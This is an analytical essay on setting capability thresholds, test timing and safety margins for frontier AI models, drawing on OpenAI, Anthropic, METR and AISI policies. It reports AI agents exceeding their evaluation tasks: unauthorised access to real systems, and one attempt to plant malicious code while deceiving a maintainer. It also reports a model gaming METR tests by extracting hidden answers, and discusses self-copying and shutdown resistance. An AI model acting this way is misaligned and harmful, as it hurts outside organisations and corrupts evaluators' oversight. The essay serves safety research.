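OpenAI's two levels date from April 2025. Its earlier policy also had Low and Medium levels. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* concedes that these could be seen as having no function, but says they were valuable as part of a scale on which outsiders could place a model and discuss how dangerous it was. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that the model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to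 "evolve" the policy. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes two additions: safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and a safety review before a model advances to the next stage of development. Both concern the evidence OpenAI wants to see at each stage, and neither settles how much help to a novice is "meaningful".

### Sources of indefiniteness

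Words like "meaningfully" and "significantly" are the most obvious problem. In the study CSIS cites, a model multiplied non-experts' odds of writing a feasible virus protocol by 4.7. Some readers will consider that significant help, while others will object that a protocol is a long way from a virus, let alone a weapon. Further trials could make the 4.7 figure more precise, but someone would still have to decide how large an increase counts as significant. Choosing a number only helps if it is clear what the number measures, as Anthropic found with its doubling.

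Better wording would still not establish how test scores relate to harm. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it can find tests of abilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm", but nobody can check how closely they track it while the harm has never happened. Anthropic at first specified its tests in advance. It dropped them in October 2024 because fixed tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and chose instead to argue more generally that a model is far enough from the threshold. Its current policy acknowledges that it cannot say in much detail in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. This lets evaluators use the best test available, but in effect they choose the alarm score after seeing the results. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out an earlier version of its research threshold required assessments "more subjective than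 we would like".

Karnofsky's limit evals could reduce this uncertainty by showing which scores on cheap tests correspond to success at a realistic task, but evaluators would still have to estimate how much a model that succeeds would raise the chance of a real attack.

Automated research poses a further difficulty because the most direct evidence arrives late. OpenAI calls a fivefold speed-up a "lagging indicator", since the company would have to observe several months of very fast progress to establish it. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Anthropic told investors that it had not always noticed accelerations promptly and might fail to notice one in time in future. Anthropic's definition allows for this by counting a doubling that the company either observes or expects. As a result, the threshold is no longer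 tied to any particular model. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared the threshold met in November 2026 on the basis of future models, one day after the date of a document stating that its newest released model had not met it.

Other thresholds move because they depend on users and defences. OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks concerns "reasonably hardened targets", and what is reasonable changes as defenders improve. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, considered this typical of what AI was uncovering across the industry. A model that could exploit only those flaws would have stopped being a threat to Anthropic once they were fixed. Using the tools of 2021 as a baseline does not solve this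 problem, because it holds constant what attackers had before the model but not the defences.

The threshold also depends on who is using the model. For known weapons, Anthropic considers people with an undergraduate degree. For novel weapons, it considers a programme with millions of dollars and researchers with recent doctorates from leading universities. A developer that tested only with students could learn little about the second group. Researchers can find the threshold for a particular user and set of defences, but they have to repeat the work when either changes. Covid-19 researchers had a similar problem when they found that the amount of viral RNA corresponding to live virus rises during an infection.

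People also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential draft law from Anthropic that Politico obtained. Anthropic proposed blocking models that threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. OpenAI's definition of severe harm begins at thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars, which is at least 40 times as many casualties and 200 times as much money. The comparison is not exact, since one is a proposed legal standard and the other describes where a company concentrates its attention. Definitions can also differ within one company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to meet European law, allows for the company's Preparedness Framework to define catastrophic risk differently.

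A developer must also decide whose risk to count. Anthropic used to promise that it would reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now treats the strictest precautions as recommendations for the whole industry, which it cannot promise to follow alone. It argues that if careful developers paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. On this view, a capability that is intolerable in the first model to have it might be tolerable in the fifth, because the fifth adds less to the total danger. Critics can reply that every developer after the first could make the same argument. Researchers can estimate how many deaths a policy risks, but their estimates cannot determine how many to accept or whether that number should depend on what competitors do. Amodei's proposed legislation leaves that decision to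 regulators, who could block models whose risks they consider unacceptable.

Finally, a threshold can be known only to the people running the test. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports that the White House completed a voluntary framework in August 2026 for testing whether advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks. Unless the government publishes the level of hacking ability it considers dangerous, outsiders cannot tell how close a tested model came to that level or whether the level was sensible.

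How much detail to disclose about a threshold is a judgment that experiments can't settle. Secrecy can be justified, since a detailed list of dangerous tasks may be useful to an attacker, and published test questions can end up in the training data of later models. Anthropic reserves the right to remove information from its public risk reports if someone could exploit it, but it must share the unredacted version with at least 200 employees. It must also share that version with an outside reviewer if the omissions are significant and the report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold. This lets people who didn't write the report check the criteria, though the public has to trust the reviewer.

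### Deriving a threshold from a threat model

A threat model describes who might cause a certain harm, what steps they would have to take, and what currently stops them. If they are stopped by a lack of knowledge or skill, a developer can set the capability threshold at the point where an AI model would supply it. Karnofsky's 2024 example of such a threshold is a model that guides a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. This threshold assumes that some people would like to make such a weapon and that most of them don't know how.

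OpenAI sets thresholds only for dangers that meet five conditions. There must be a plausible path from the model to the harm, and it must be possible to test for the relevant ability. The harm must be severe by OpenAI's definition and new, meaning that the same people could not have caused it on the same scale and at the same cost with the tools of 2021. Finally, the harm must happen at once or be impossible to repair. This condition explains why testing in advance is necessary, because if a harm builds up slowly and is reversible, society can wait for the first cases and then respond.

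The conditions exclude help with nuclear weapons and a model's ability to copy itself and resist being shut down, so OpenAI does not yet set thresholds for them. It studies them as "research categories" until it has better threat models or better tests.

Anthropic derives its threshold for novel weapons in more detail. The harm is an event at least as bad as the Covid-19 pandemic. The likely cause is a well-funded team of trained scientists, limited by a shortage of top specialists, of whom there may be only a few hundred in the world. A model therefore reaches the threshold when the team could use it in place of such a specialist for the whole job, from designing the agent to spreading it. This gives evaluators a definite standard of comparison, but they still have to decide which tests a specialist would pass and what score counts as matching one.

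A threshold of this kind covers only the path to danger that its writers had in mind. Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that Anthropic's 2026 rewording narrowed the threshold to replacing scarce experts and left out every other way a model might help. For instance, a model might save years of work for a team that already has its specialist. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* makes a similar objection to Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, arguing that Anthropic's reasoning overlooks the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before it can do all of that research. The danger might then arrive while the model still visibly cannot replace Anthropic's researchers.

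A different problem is that a threshold set before the threat model is ready may turn out not to warrant stronger safeguards. Anthropic's original 2023 policy had a threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to survive and spread without human help. The company later explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were. By October 2024 it had concluded that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not call for stronger safeguards. It replaced the threshold with a checkpoint, at which it would test the model further and speed up its preparations.

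A developer can also set a threshold by working backwards from the time it needs to respond. OpenAI expects that a model at the Critical level for automated research would require large investments in security and safety research, which take a long time to prepare. It therefore set the High level at an earlier milestone, by which it must have made significant progress on those investments. The placement of such a milestone depends on both how quickly models improve and what they can do when they reach it.

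## When in a model's life the risk arises, and whether testing before release catches it

The risk period is the time during which an undetected case can do harm. For a person with Covid-19, it lasts about a week and ends by itself. For an AI model, it begins when the model first becomes able to do serious harm, possibly during training. The capability doesn't fade, so the risk period lasts as long as anyone can run a copy of the model, unless better defences end it sooner, for instance when software companies fix the flaws the model could exploit.

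The danger can also grow after release, as users find better prompts, connect the model to new tools or train it further. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in 2026 that how hard a task an AI agent can solve in a test depends on the limit set on its computing power. An agent is a model that works through many steps on its own, using tools. A user who gives the same model more computing power than the evaluators did can therefore get it to solve harder tasks.

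A single test before release shows what people could do with the model at that time. In October 2024 AISI listed changes that might justify testing a released model again, including new tools, further training, and the ability to take in longer texts. The developer knows when it adds a tool, but it may not notice when users find a better way to run the model. The developer can allow for some of these changes by setting the alarm score lower. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) may test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before and after release.

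### Harm before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, argues that testing just before release suits products that mainly endanger their users, such as cars, toys and medical devices. An unsafe car hurts few people while it stays in the factory, but a powerful AI model could hurt people outside the company before it has any customers.

METR describes three ways a model could cause harm before its release. Someone could steal the model's weights, employees could secretly use the model for their own ends, or the model could act against its developer's intentions, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. The third could happen even during training. By the time evaluators run a test just before release, the public has already been exposed to all three risks.

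METR also notes that some steps are easier to reverse than others. The table gives METR's reasoning and adds a row for open weights, which anyone can download.

| Stage | How harm could arise | What remains if the developer stops |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model takes harmful actions, or someone steals its weights | The risk of theft, because the weights still exist |
| Internal use | Employees misuse the model, or it acts outside its instructions | The risk of theft |
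| Release on the developer's own servers | Outsiders misuse the model | The risk of theft |
| Release of the weights | Outsiders misuse the model and remove its safeguards | Every copy that people have downloaded |

METR recommends trying to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and testing for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. Testing cannot prevent theft, so METR also wants developers to secure their existing weights before they build more powerful models. Early warning of dangerous capabilities would help developers judge how much security they need and by when. METR objects to treating an unreleased model as safe, but it still considers testing before release probably necessary because it can prevent misuse by customers.

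METR thinks secrecy makes the problem worse because the public bears a risk it doesn't know about and hasn't agreed to. It therefore asks developers to disclose dangerous capabilities and how they decide whether to build larger models, even if they don't plan to release the models.

### The incidents of summer 2026

METR based its argument on what might happen, but in summer 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that models under evaluation had acted against real people or systems. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cyber evaluations. According to The Space Lab's *Trump’s White House Is Testing OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google* (2026), Anthropic found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations.

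AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers a case that happened between 25 and 28 July. It describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models, in which AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and deceive the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

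Nine runs in 43 is about one in five, but that rate isn't a reliable guide for other evaluators. The runs were not independent, because some agents found and reused material an earlier agent had left online. AISI had also set up the task wrongly in some runs, so the agent believed it could not succeed by the intended route. But agents also went beyond their task in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

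These cases support METR's claim about autonomous action, but they provide no evidence about theft or misuse by employees. They also differ from METR's examples of a model pursuing its own goals, because AISI concluded that its agents were trying to complete their assigned task. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that, judging by later tests, the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. If so, the models were more dangerous to outsiders during the evaluation than they would have been when used by ordinary customers.

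Testing a model for dangerous capabilities can itself cause harm, a problem with no real equivalent in medical screening, where taking a swab doesn't make anyone more infectious. The evaluation has to give the model the chance to use its most dangerous capabilities, often with its safeguards off, or it will underestimate what the model can do. Earlier and more frequent testing, as METR recommends, therefore creates more occasions for harm unless evaluators have secure test environments first.

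AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the behaviour had begun up to three days earlier. General security monitoring detected it, and nobody was watching the evaluation as it ran. AISI acknowledged that it had accepted the risks of giving earlier models internet access and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. The NCSC, Britain's national cyber security agency, warned that detecting such incidents afterwards would not be enough.

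AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of its testing around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Its staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation. They have monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a run, and they assume when planning that a capable model may try to go beyond its task.

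OpenAI expanded its monitoring of models still in development. It had concentrated on internal use and its most advanced training runs, leaving out some other runs in which models used tools. By August it required monitoring for all evaluations with tools, and for all reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results), on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers.

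The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, when new security requirements were in place. It now wants stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a leading developer publicly slowed a model specifically over cyber concerns.

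Many evaluations take place outside developers' offices, so OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, how testers isolate the models, and when testers must stop. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for developers, calls for urgent discussion of standards for internet access during pre-release evaluations.

Most of these changes concern monitoring, which catches a harmful action while it is happening, whereas a capability test is supposed to warn that such an action is possible. OpenAI used both with Astra. Early evidence that the model might have reached the Critical level led the company to monitor all of Astra's work with tools from 7 August, before release. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) said that risks were now emerging "earlier, during AI development itself". METR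 had argued something similar 21 months before.

### Why release is still a good time to test

For misuse by outsiders, release matters more than any earlier stage. Access expands from a company's employees to anyone who can open an account, including people the company would never hire. Release may not change the model's capability, but it sharply raises the number of serious attempts in the formula that multiplies attempts by the added chance of success.

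Some tests also have to wait until then because the safeguards aren't finished any earlier. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A test early in training could have indicated that Astra was becoming good at hacking, but it couldn't have measured how well the finished product would refuse hacking requests.

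A developer that runs a model on its own servers can widen access in stages. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities, and then to extend it to more people doing defensive work. If a test has missed a dangerous capability, fewer people can exploit it while access is limited, and the developer can still withdraw access.

Developers who release a model's weights openly get no second chance, because nobody can recall the copies. Users can also retrain the model, so the last test before release has to allow for everything people might do to it later. Safeguards built into the weights may not last. In October 2026 AISI found that leaving dangerous material out of the training data of open-weight protein models was effective, but that the protection would not necessarily survive further training.

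Tests of closed models can give some warning of what open models will soon be able to do. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. If the gap stays at 4 to 7 months, defenders who learn of a dangerous cyber capability when a closed model is released have perhaps half a year before anyone can download an open model with a similar capability.

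### How long outside testers get

Outside testers often have little time before release. SecureBio had four business days with Astra, though several evaluators consider 20 or more necessary. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that AISI published its findings on an earlier Mythos model six days after Anthropic announced it. Testers can find a fault quickly, but showing that a model has no such fault takes much longer. The same article reports that AISI's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot.

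In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed that developers share models for review up to 30 days before release. Business Standard reports that sharing would be voluntary at first but could become mandatory. The reviews would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and attempts by agents to bypass safeguards, and would apply to the most advanced open and closed models from any country. Thirty calendar days contain about 21 business days, so the proposal would just meet the evaluators' standard if developers allowed the full period. Hassabis also wants the tests updated every quarter, which would help with new models but would not by itself require anyone to retest old ones.

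Developers have commercial reasons to resist long reviews. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* cites a warning from David Sacks, a White House adviser, that overzealous testing could slow deployment and hinder innovation. If open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks, as AISI's figures suggest, a one-month wait uses up roughly a seventh to a quarter of a closed model's lead. The loss would be smaller if open-weight developers waited too, but voluntary reviews can't guarantee that.

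Testers may also get no access at all. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that AISI could not test Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its launch on 1 September. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their next models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. In October the British government announced that it had regained access, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that this access depends on voluntary agreements, and the minister declined to promise that it would be permanent.

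How useful a late test result is depends on the kind of release. A Covid-19 result loses value quickly because the person is infecting others while the laboratory works, but a model's capability doesn't pass as an infection does. If a company offers a model for a year and misuse occurs at a steady rate, a result that arrives a month after release still comes before eleven-twelfths of the misuse. The result may be of very little use, however, if a single early misuse would be catastrophic or if the weights are already public.

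AISI's finding about Astra, for example, reached the public late. On 28 September, after Astra's release, AISI reported that in simulations the model carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none. The two tests set up different situations, so both results may be correct. AISI had tested Astra before release and may have warned OpenAI privately, but customers did not have AISI's finding when they chose whether to use the model. OpenAI could still tighten the safeguards on its own servers, which it could not have done for copies of the weights on other people's computers.

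## How far below the threshold the alarm must be set

A developer that waited for a model to score at the capability threshold would often act too late. The model may improve before the next test, a determined user may get more out of it than the evaluators did (the elicitation shortfall), and measurement error may have made the score too low. The safety margin, which is the distance between the alarm score and the threshold, has to allow for all three.

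### The margin in numbers

METR rates models by their "50% time horizon". eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. It doesn't measure how long the model can keep running.

Suppose that a model becomes dangerous at a horizon of 40 hours, and that horizons double every four months. The developer tests every two months, during which the horizon grows by a factor of 1.41. A determined user could get twice the horizon that the evaluators got, and the score may be too low by a factor of 1.5. Then:

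alarm score = threshold ÷ (growth × shortfall × error) = 40 ÷ (1.41 × 2 × 1.5) ≈ 9.4 hours

If a model scores just under 9.4 hours and that score is too low by the full factor of 1.5, an accurate measurement would be 14.1 hours. A determined user could raise that to 28.3 hours, and two months of development would bring it to 40 hours by the next test.

The figures are invented, and no developer uses a 40-hour threshold. OpenAI's Astra can already finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information.

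In the worst case, this alarm goes off on the day the model becomes dangerous, which leaves no time to prepare. If the safeguards take three months to build and development continues meanwhile, the margin must be 1.68 times larger, which lowers the alarm to 5.6 hours. A developer that pauses development when the alarm goes off does not need this extra margin.

The calculation also assumes that the shortfall and the error are both at their worst at the same time. This cautious assumption is easier to defend than treating the two as independent, because the shortfall isn't random. Evaluators who prompt a model badly will underestimate its abilities every time. If the two were instead combined the way statisticians combine random errors, they would amount to a factor of 2.2 rather than 3, and the alarm could be set at about 12.7 hours.

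The choice of a 50% success rate also matters, because someone who can tell whether an attempt has worked, and can try again, may be satisfied with a model that succeeds one time in ten. At that rate, the model can handle tasks longer than its 50% horizon.

### When the threshold is a range

Now suppose that nobody knows where the danger begins, and that experts put it anywhere from 20 to 80 hours. A developer that wants to be safe in every case has to work from 20, which halves the alarm score to about 4.7 hours. If the danger really begins at 80 hours, an alarm at 18.9 would have been enough. A model's horizon takes two doublings to grow from 4.7 to 18.9, so the developer introduces its safeguards eight months earlier than necessary:

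months too early = doubling time × log2(highest threshold ÷ lowest threshold) = 4 × log2(80 ÷ 20) = 8

This vagueness can make the safeguards at most eight months early. They come four months early if the danger begins at 40 hours, and on time if it begins at 20.

In Covid-19 testing, a much larger difference caused a much shorter delay. Viral load grows about thirtyfold a day, so a test that was 100 times less sensitive turned positive only a day or so later. Health officials could be vague about the dangerous level, at least while an infection was growing, because the virus passed through the whole disputed range in a day or two. At the same growth rate, a fourfold uncertainty about the dangerous amount of virus would mean a delay of about ten hours. For an AI model whose horizon doubles every four months, a fourfold uncertainty would mean a delay of about eight months, and a hundredfold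 uncertainty more than two years.

Slower growth thus increases the time lost to vagueness, though it also reduces the part of the margin that covers the time between tests. If capability doubled every two months, the developer would lose only four months to the same vagueness, but would have to test more often or set the alarm even lower.

### How fast capability grows

METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR updated the chart in November 2026 with longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal, the doubling time is now roughly 3.6 months. Using 3.6 months instead of 4 in the first example lowers the alarm only from 9.4 hours to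 9.1.

Larger differences in the growth rate matter much more, especially when tests are far apart. The table gives the alarm score for a 40-hour threshold, assuming the same shortfall and error as before.

| Capability doubles every | Alarm if tests are 2 months apart | Alarm if tests are 6 months apart |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 11.2 hours | 7.9 hours |
| 4 months | 9.4 hours | 4.7 hours |
| 2 months | 6.7 hours | 1.7 hours |

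The bottom row may not be far-fetched. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and concluded that, as of October 2026, the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year before. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that METR thought the speedup could be between 1.3 and 3 times, and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most convincing. METR measured the speedup with test scores other than the time horizon. If the same speedup applied to time horizons, a doubling time of four months would become two.

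Part of METR's evidence came from three internal models better than anything Anthropic had released. Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still claim that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed. An outside evaluator who estimates growth from released models may therefore set the alarm too high for models still in development.

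Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* takes the opposite view of the trend, comparing METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work, where tasks are messier than in a benchmark. Between June and October, the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If danger depends on such messy work, a margin based on METR's trend is larger than it needs to be.

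Each of the two rates may be right for a different danger. Finding and exploiting a software flaw resembles a benchmark task because the attacker can check whether the exploit works, whereas running a secret weapons programme involves much work that nobody can check automatically. A developer could use a different growth rate for each danger. If it has to pick one, the faster rate is safer, but it leads to safeguards being introduced too soon.

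### Errors of measurement

An error factor of 1.5 is optimistic. METR publishes a 95% confidence interval with each time horizon, and the top of the interval is usually much more than 1.5 times the estimate. The table compares the two for three models. Its last column gives the alarm level for the 40-hour threshold, using the ratio of the top of the interval to the estimate instead of the invented factor of 1.5.

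| Model | Estimate | 95% interval | Top ÷ estimate | Alarm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2.7 hours | 1.25 to 5.8 hours | 2.2 | 6.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 5.5 | 2.6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 3.5 | 4.0 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 161 | 5 minutes |

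METR considered the first of these models a low-risk, incremental improvement, and that model's interval shows how precise the method can be when a model is well within the range of the tasks. The second interval is much wider. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs some tasks a model can solve and some it can't in order to bracket its ability. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which made it difficult to say how much better it might be. METR's David Rein said that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

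Measurement error affects where a developer can set its alarm. The error is largest near the top of the test's range, so a test with no tasks much longer than the alarm score will be least reliable where the developer has to make its decision. Harder tasks reduce the error, but before the models arrive, someone has to write those tasks and find people with the time to complete them for comparison.

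Another weakness is that models can cheat on the tests. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests its answer would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

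METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Leaving out the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, but removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The choice of scoring rule alone changes the estimate by a factor of at least 24, which equals a year and a half of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

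None of the three rules is clearly right for a safety test. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may underestimate the model's ability. Counting it as a success overestimates that ability if the model could only do the task by finding the answer. But in a hacking evaluation, breaking into the test environment may be direct evidence of the ability evaluators are worried about.

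METR did not consider any of its three numbers robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded from these that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for automated research. That may well have been right, but the test was meant to catch a model that departed from the trend, and relying on the trend assumes that this model had not. OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

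### Testing in two stages

A low alarm is easier to accept if it triggers a better test before it triggers safeguards. Suppose again that the threshold lies between 20 and 80 hours, and that any model scoring above 4.7 hours gets a more thorough test. If that test reduces both the shortfall and the error to a factor of 1.2, the developer can wait to introduce safeguards until it gives 9.8 hours, about four months later than without it. Safeguards may still come eight months too soon, because the second test doesn't narrow the range in which the threshold lies.

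OpenAI organises its testing this way. The first stage consists of "scalable evaluations", automated tests that the company can run on every new model it plans to release. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. The second stage is a "deep dive", which can include laboratory studies, attempts by human experts to misuse the model, and assessments by outside evaluators.

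OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, reviews the first results. If no score has crossed its indicative threshold, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. It may also decide that the model has crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a deep dive. The scores alone don't determine the decision, because the group also weighs evidence such as how sound the tests were.

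OpenAI tries to reduce the elicitation shortfall by testing at the model's highest settings, with the best available tools and a version that rarely refuses. It still treats any single elicitation attempt as a lower bound on what people may get from the model later. OpenAI states in its framework that it accounts for this uncertainty, but it gives neither a factor nor a fixed interval for retesting. It tests new frontier models, and it retests existing ones after significant changes, such as letting customers train them further.

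Astra went through both stages. After early evidence of its hacking ability, OpenAI tightened security without waiting for a final decision. It had taken the same approach in 2025, when its models began to show advanced biology abilities, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). After more evaluations, OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra met the threshold. Acting on the first-stage alarm put the tighter security in place about three and a half weeks sooner than waiting for certainty would have.

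Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework explicitly accounts for capability growth between tests. It provides for an "alert threshold", a test result indicating that a model may reach a critical capability level before the next round of tests.

METR's draft template *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is for developers whose models are not yet among the most advanced. Its first stage uses cheap public benchmarks, with cut-offs that the developer sets well below the scores of human experts and of leading models from early 2024. For BioLP-Bench, which covers biological laboratory protocols, the template lists scores of 38% for the average expert, 33% for OpenAI's o1 and 20% for the older GPT-4o. If a model scores above the cut-off on any benchmark, the developer moves to the second stage, which involves finding tasks that anyone with the dangerous capability could do and trying hard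 to get the model to do them.

In the second stage, METR asks the developer to publish two benchmark scores for each danger. One is an early warning threshold, and the developer is confident that a model scoring below it has not reached the dangerous level. The other is the developer's best estimate of what a model at that level would score. The difference between the two scores is the safety margin, and publishing both would let outsiders judge whether it is wide enough.

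The template requires a new evaluation at least every six months, and for any model trained with four times the "effective compute" (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) of the last one evaluated. In Anthropic's example of normal progress, effective compute grows ninefold a year, so a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months and the six-month rule applies first. If progress were twice as fast, the increase would take less than four months and the compute rule would apply first. The compute rule therefore protects the developer if progress speeds up before the developer notices.

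Under any of these schemes, a developer that closely examines only the models that set off the alarm will not find out what its automated tests are missing. The Birmingham researchers found the infections that rapid tests had missed only because they retested students with negative results. OpenAI plans periodic deep dives to validate its scalable evaluations, and these will be most informative on models that the automated tests have cleared.

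### Limit evals as the reference standard

An in-depth evaluation can check a simpler test only if the evaluation closely resembles the dangerous task. Karnofsky intended limit evals to serve this role. Once evaluators have described a limit eval, they can look for abilities a model would need to pass it and design a simpler test for each. For instance, a model that can't spot a mistake in a laboratory protocol probably can't guide an amateur through a whole experiment.

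With results from both tests, researchers could look for a score on the cheap test below which every model fails the limit eval. They would then set the alarm below that score, leaving a margin for growth. The margin for elicitation would depend on how hard they had tried to get each model to pass the limit eval.

Limit evals also serve as a backstop for the cheap tests, which Karnofsky expected to stop providing reassurance as models improved and nearly every new one passed them. A model that passes a limit eval might still be harmless, since success in a controlled test doesn't guarantee success in the world, but there would be no harder test left to show this. He therefore argued that developers should assume there is a strong chance the model is dangerous and introduce the costly safeguards.

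This rule would settle what to do at the top of the scale without locating the threshold exactly. It works only if someone has designed the limit eval in time and the developer is willing to pay for it. A limit eval that takes months also uses up part of the margin. With capability doubling every four months, a four-month limit eval needs the alarm set half as high as an instant one would, unless development stops while it runs.

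### A model of late detection

The calculations so far treat a test as a measurement with an error. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) instead consider the chance that tests detect a dangerous capability. They arrange tests along a scale of danger, from mild to severe, and give each level a detection rate, which is higher where evaluators have more or better tests. A model's estimated danger is the highest level detected by any test.

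A model that has passed the threshold goes unnoticed if every test between the threshold and its true level misses it. When the detection rate is constant, this gives:

chance of having noticed the crossing = 1 − exp(−detection rate × distance past the threshold)

Bova and colleagues illustrate this on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5 and danger increasing by one point per period. They compare a strong set of tests with a weak one that has a quarter of its detection rate. In the second row of the table, evaluators have hardly any tests above level 6. In the third, the threshold lies in the poorly tested region. The lag is the average delay before evaluators notice that danger has crossed the threshold, counting only the cases they notice.

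| Where the tests are | Strong tests: chance of never noticing | Strong tests: lag | Weak tests: chance of never noticing | Weak tests: lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the whole scale | Close to 0 | 0.5 periods | Just under 10% | 1.5 periods |
| Few above level 6 | About 10% | Just under 0.5 | 40% | 1.27 |
| Few around or above the threshold | Over 80% | About 1 | Over 80% | About 1 |

The lag for weak tests falls from 1.5 to 1.27 when most of the severe tests disappear, because crossings that were discovered late are now missed entirely. An evaluator who judged a testing programme by how promptly it had caught past crossings could be badly misled.

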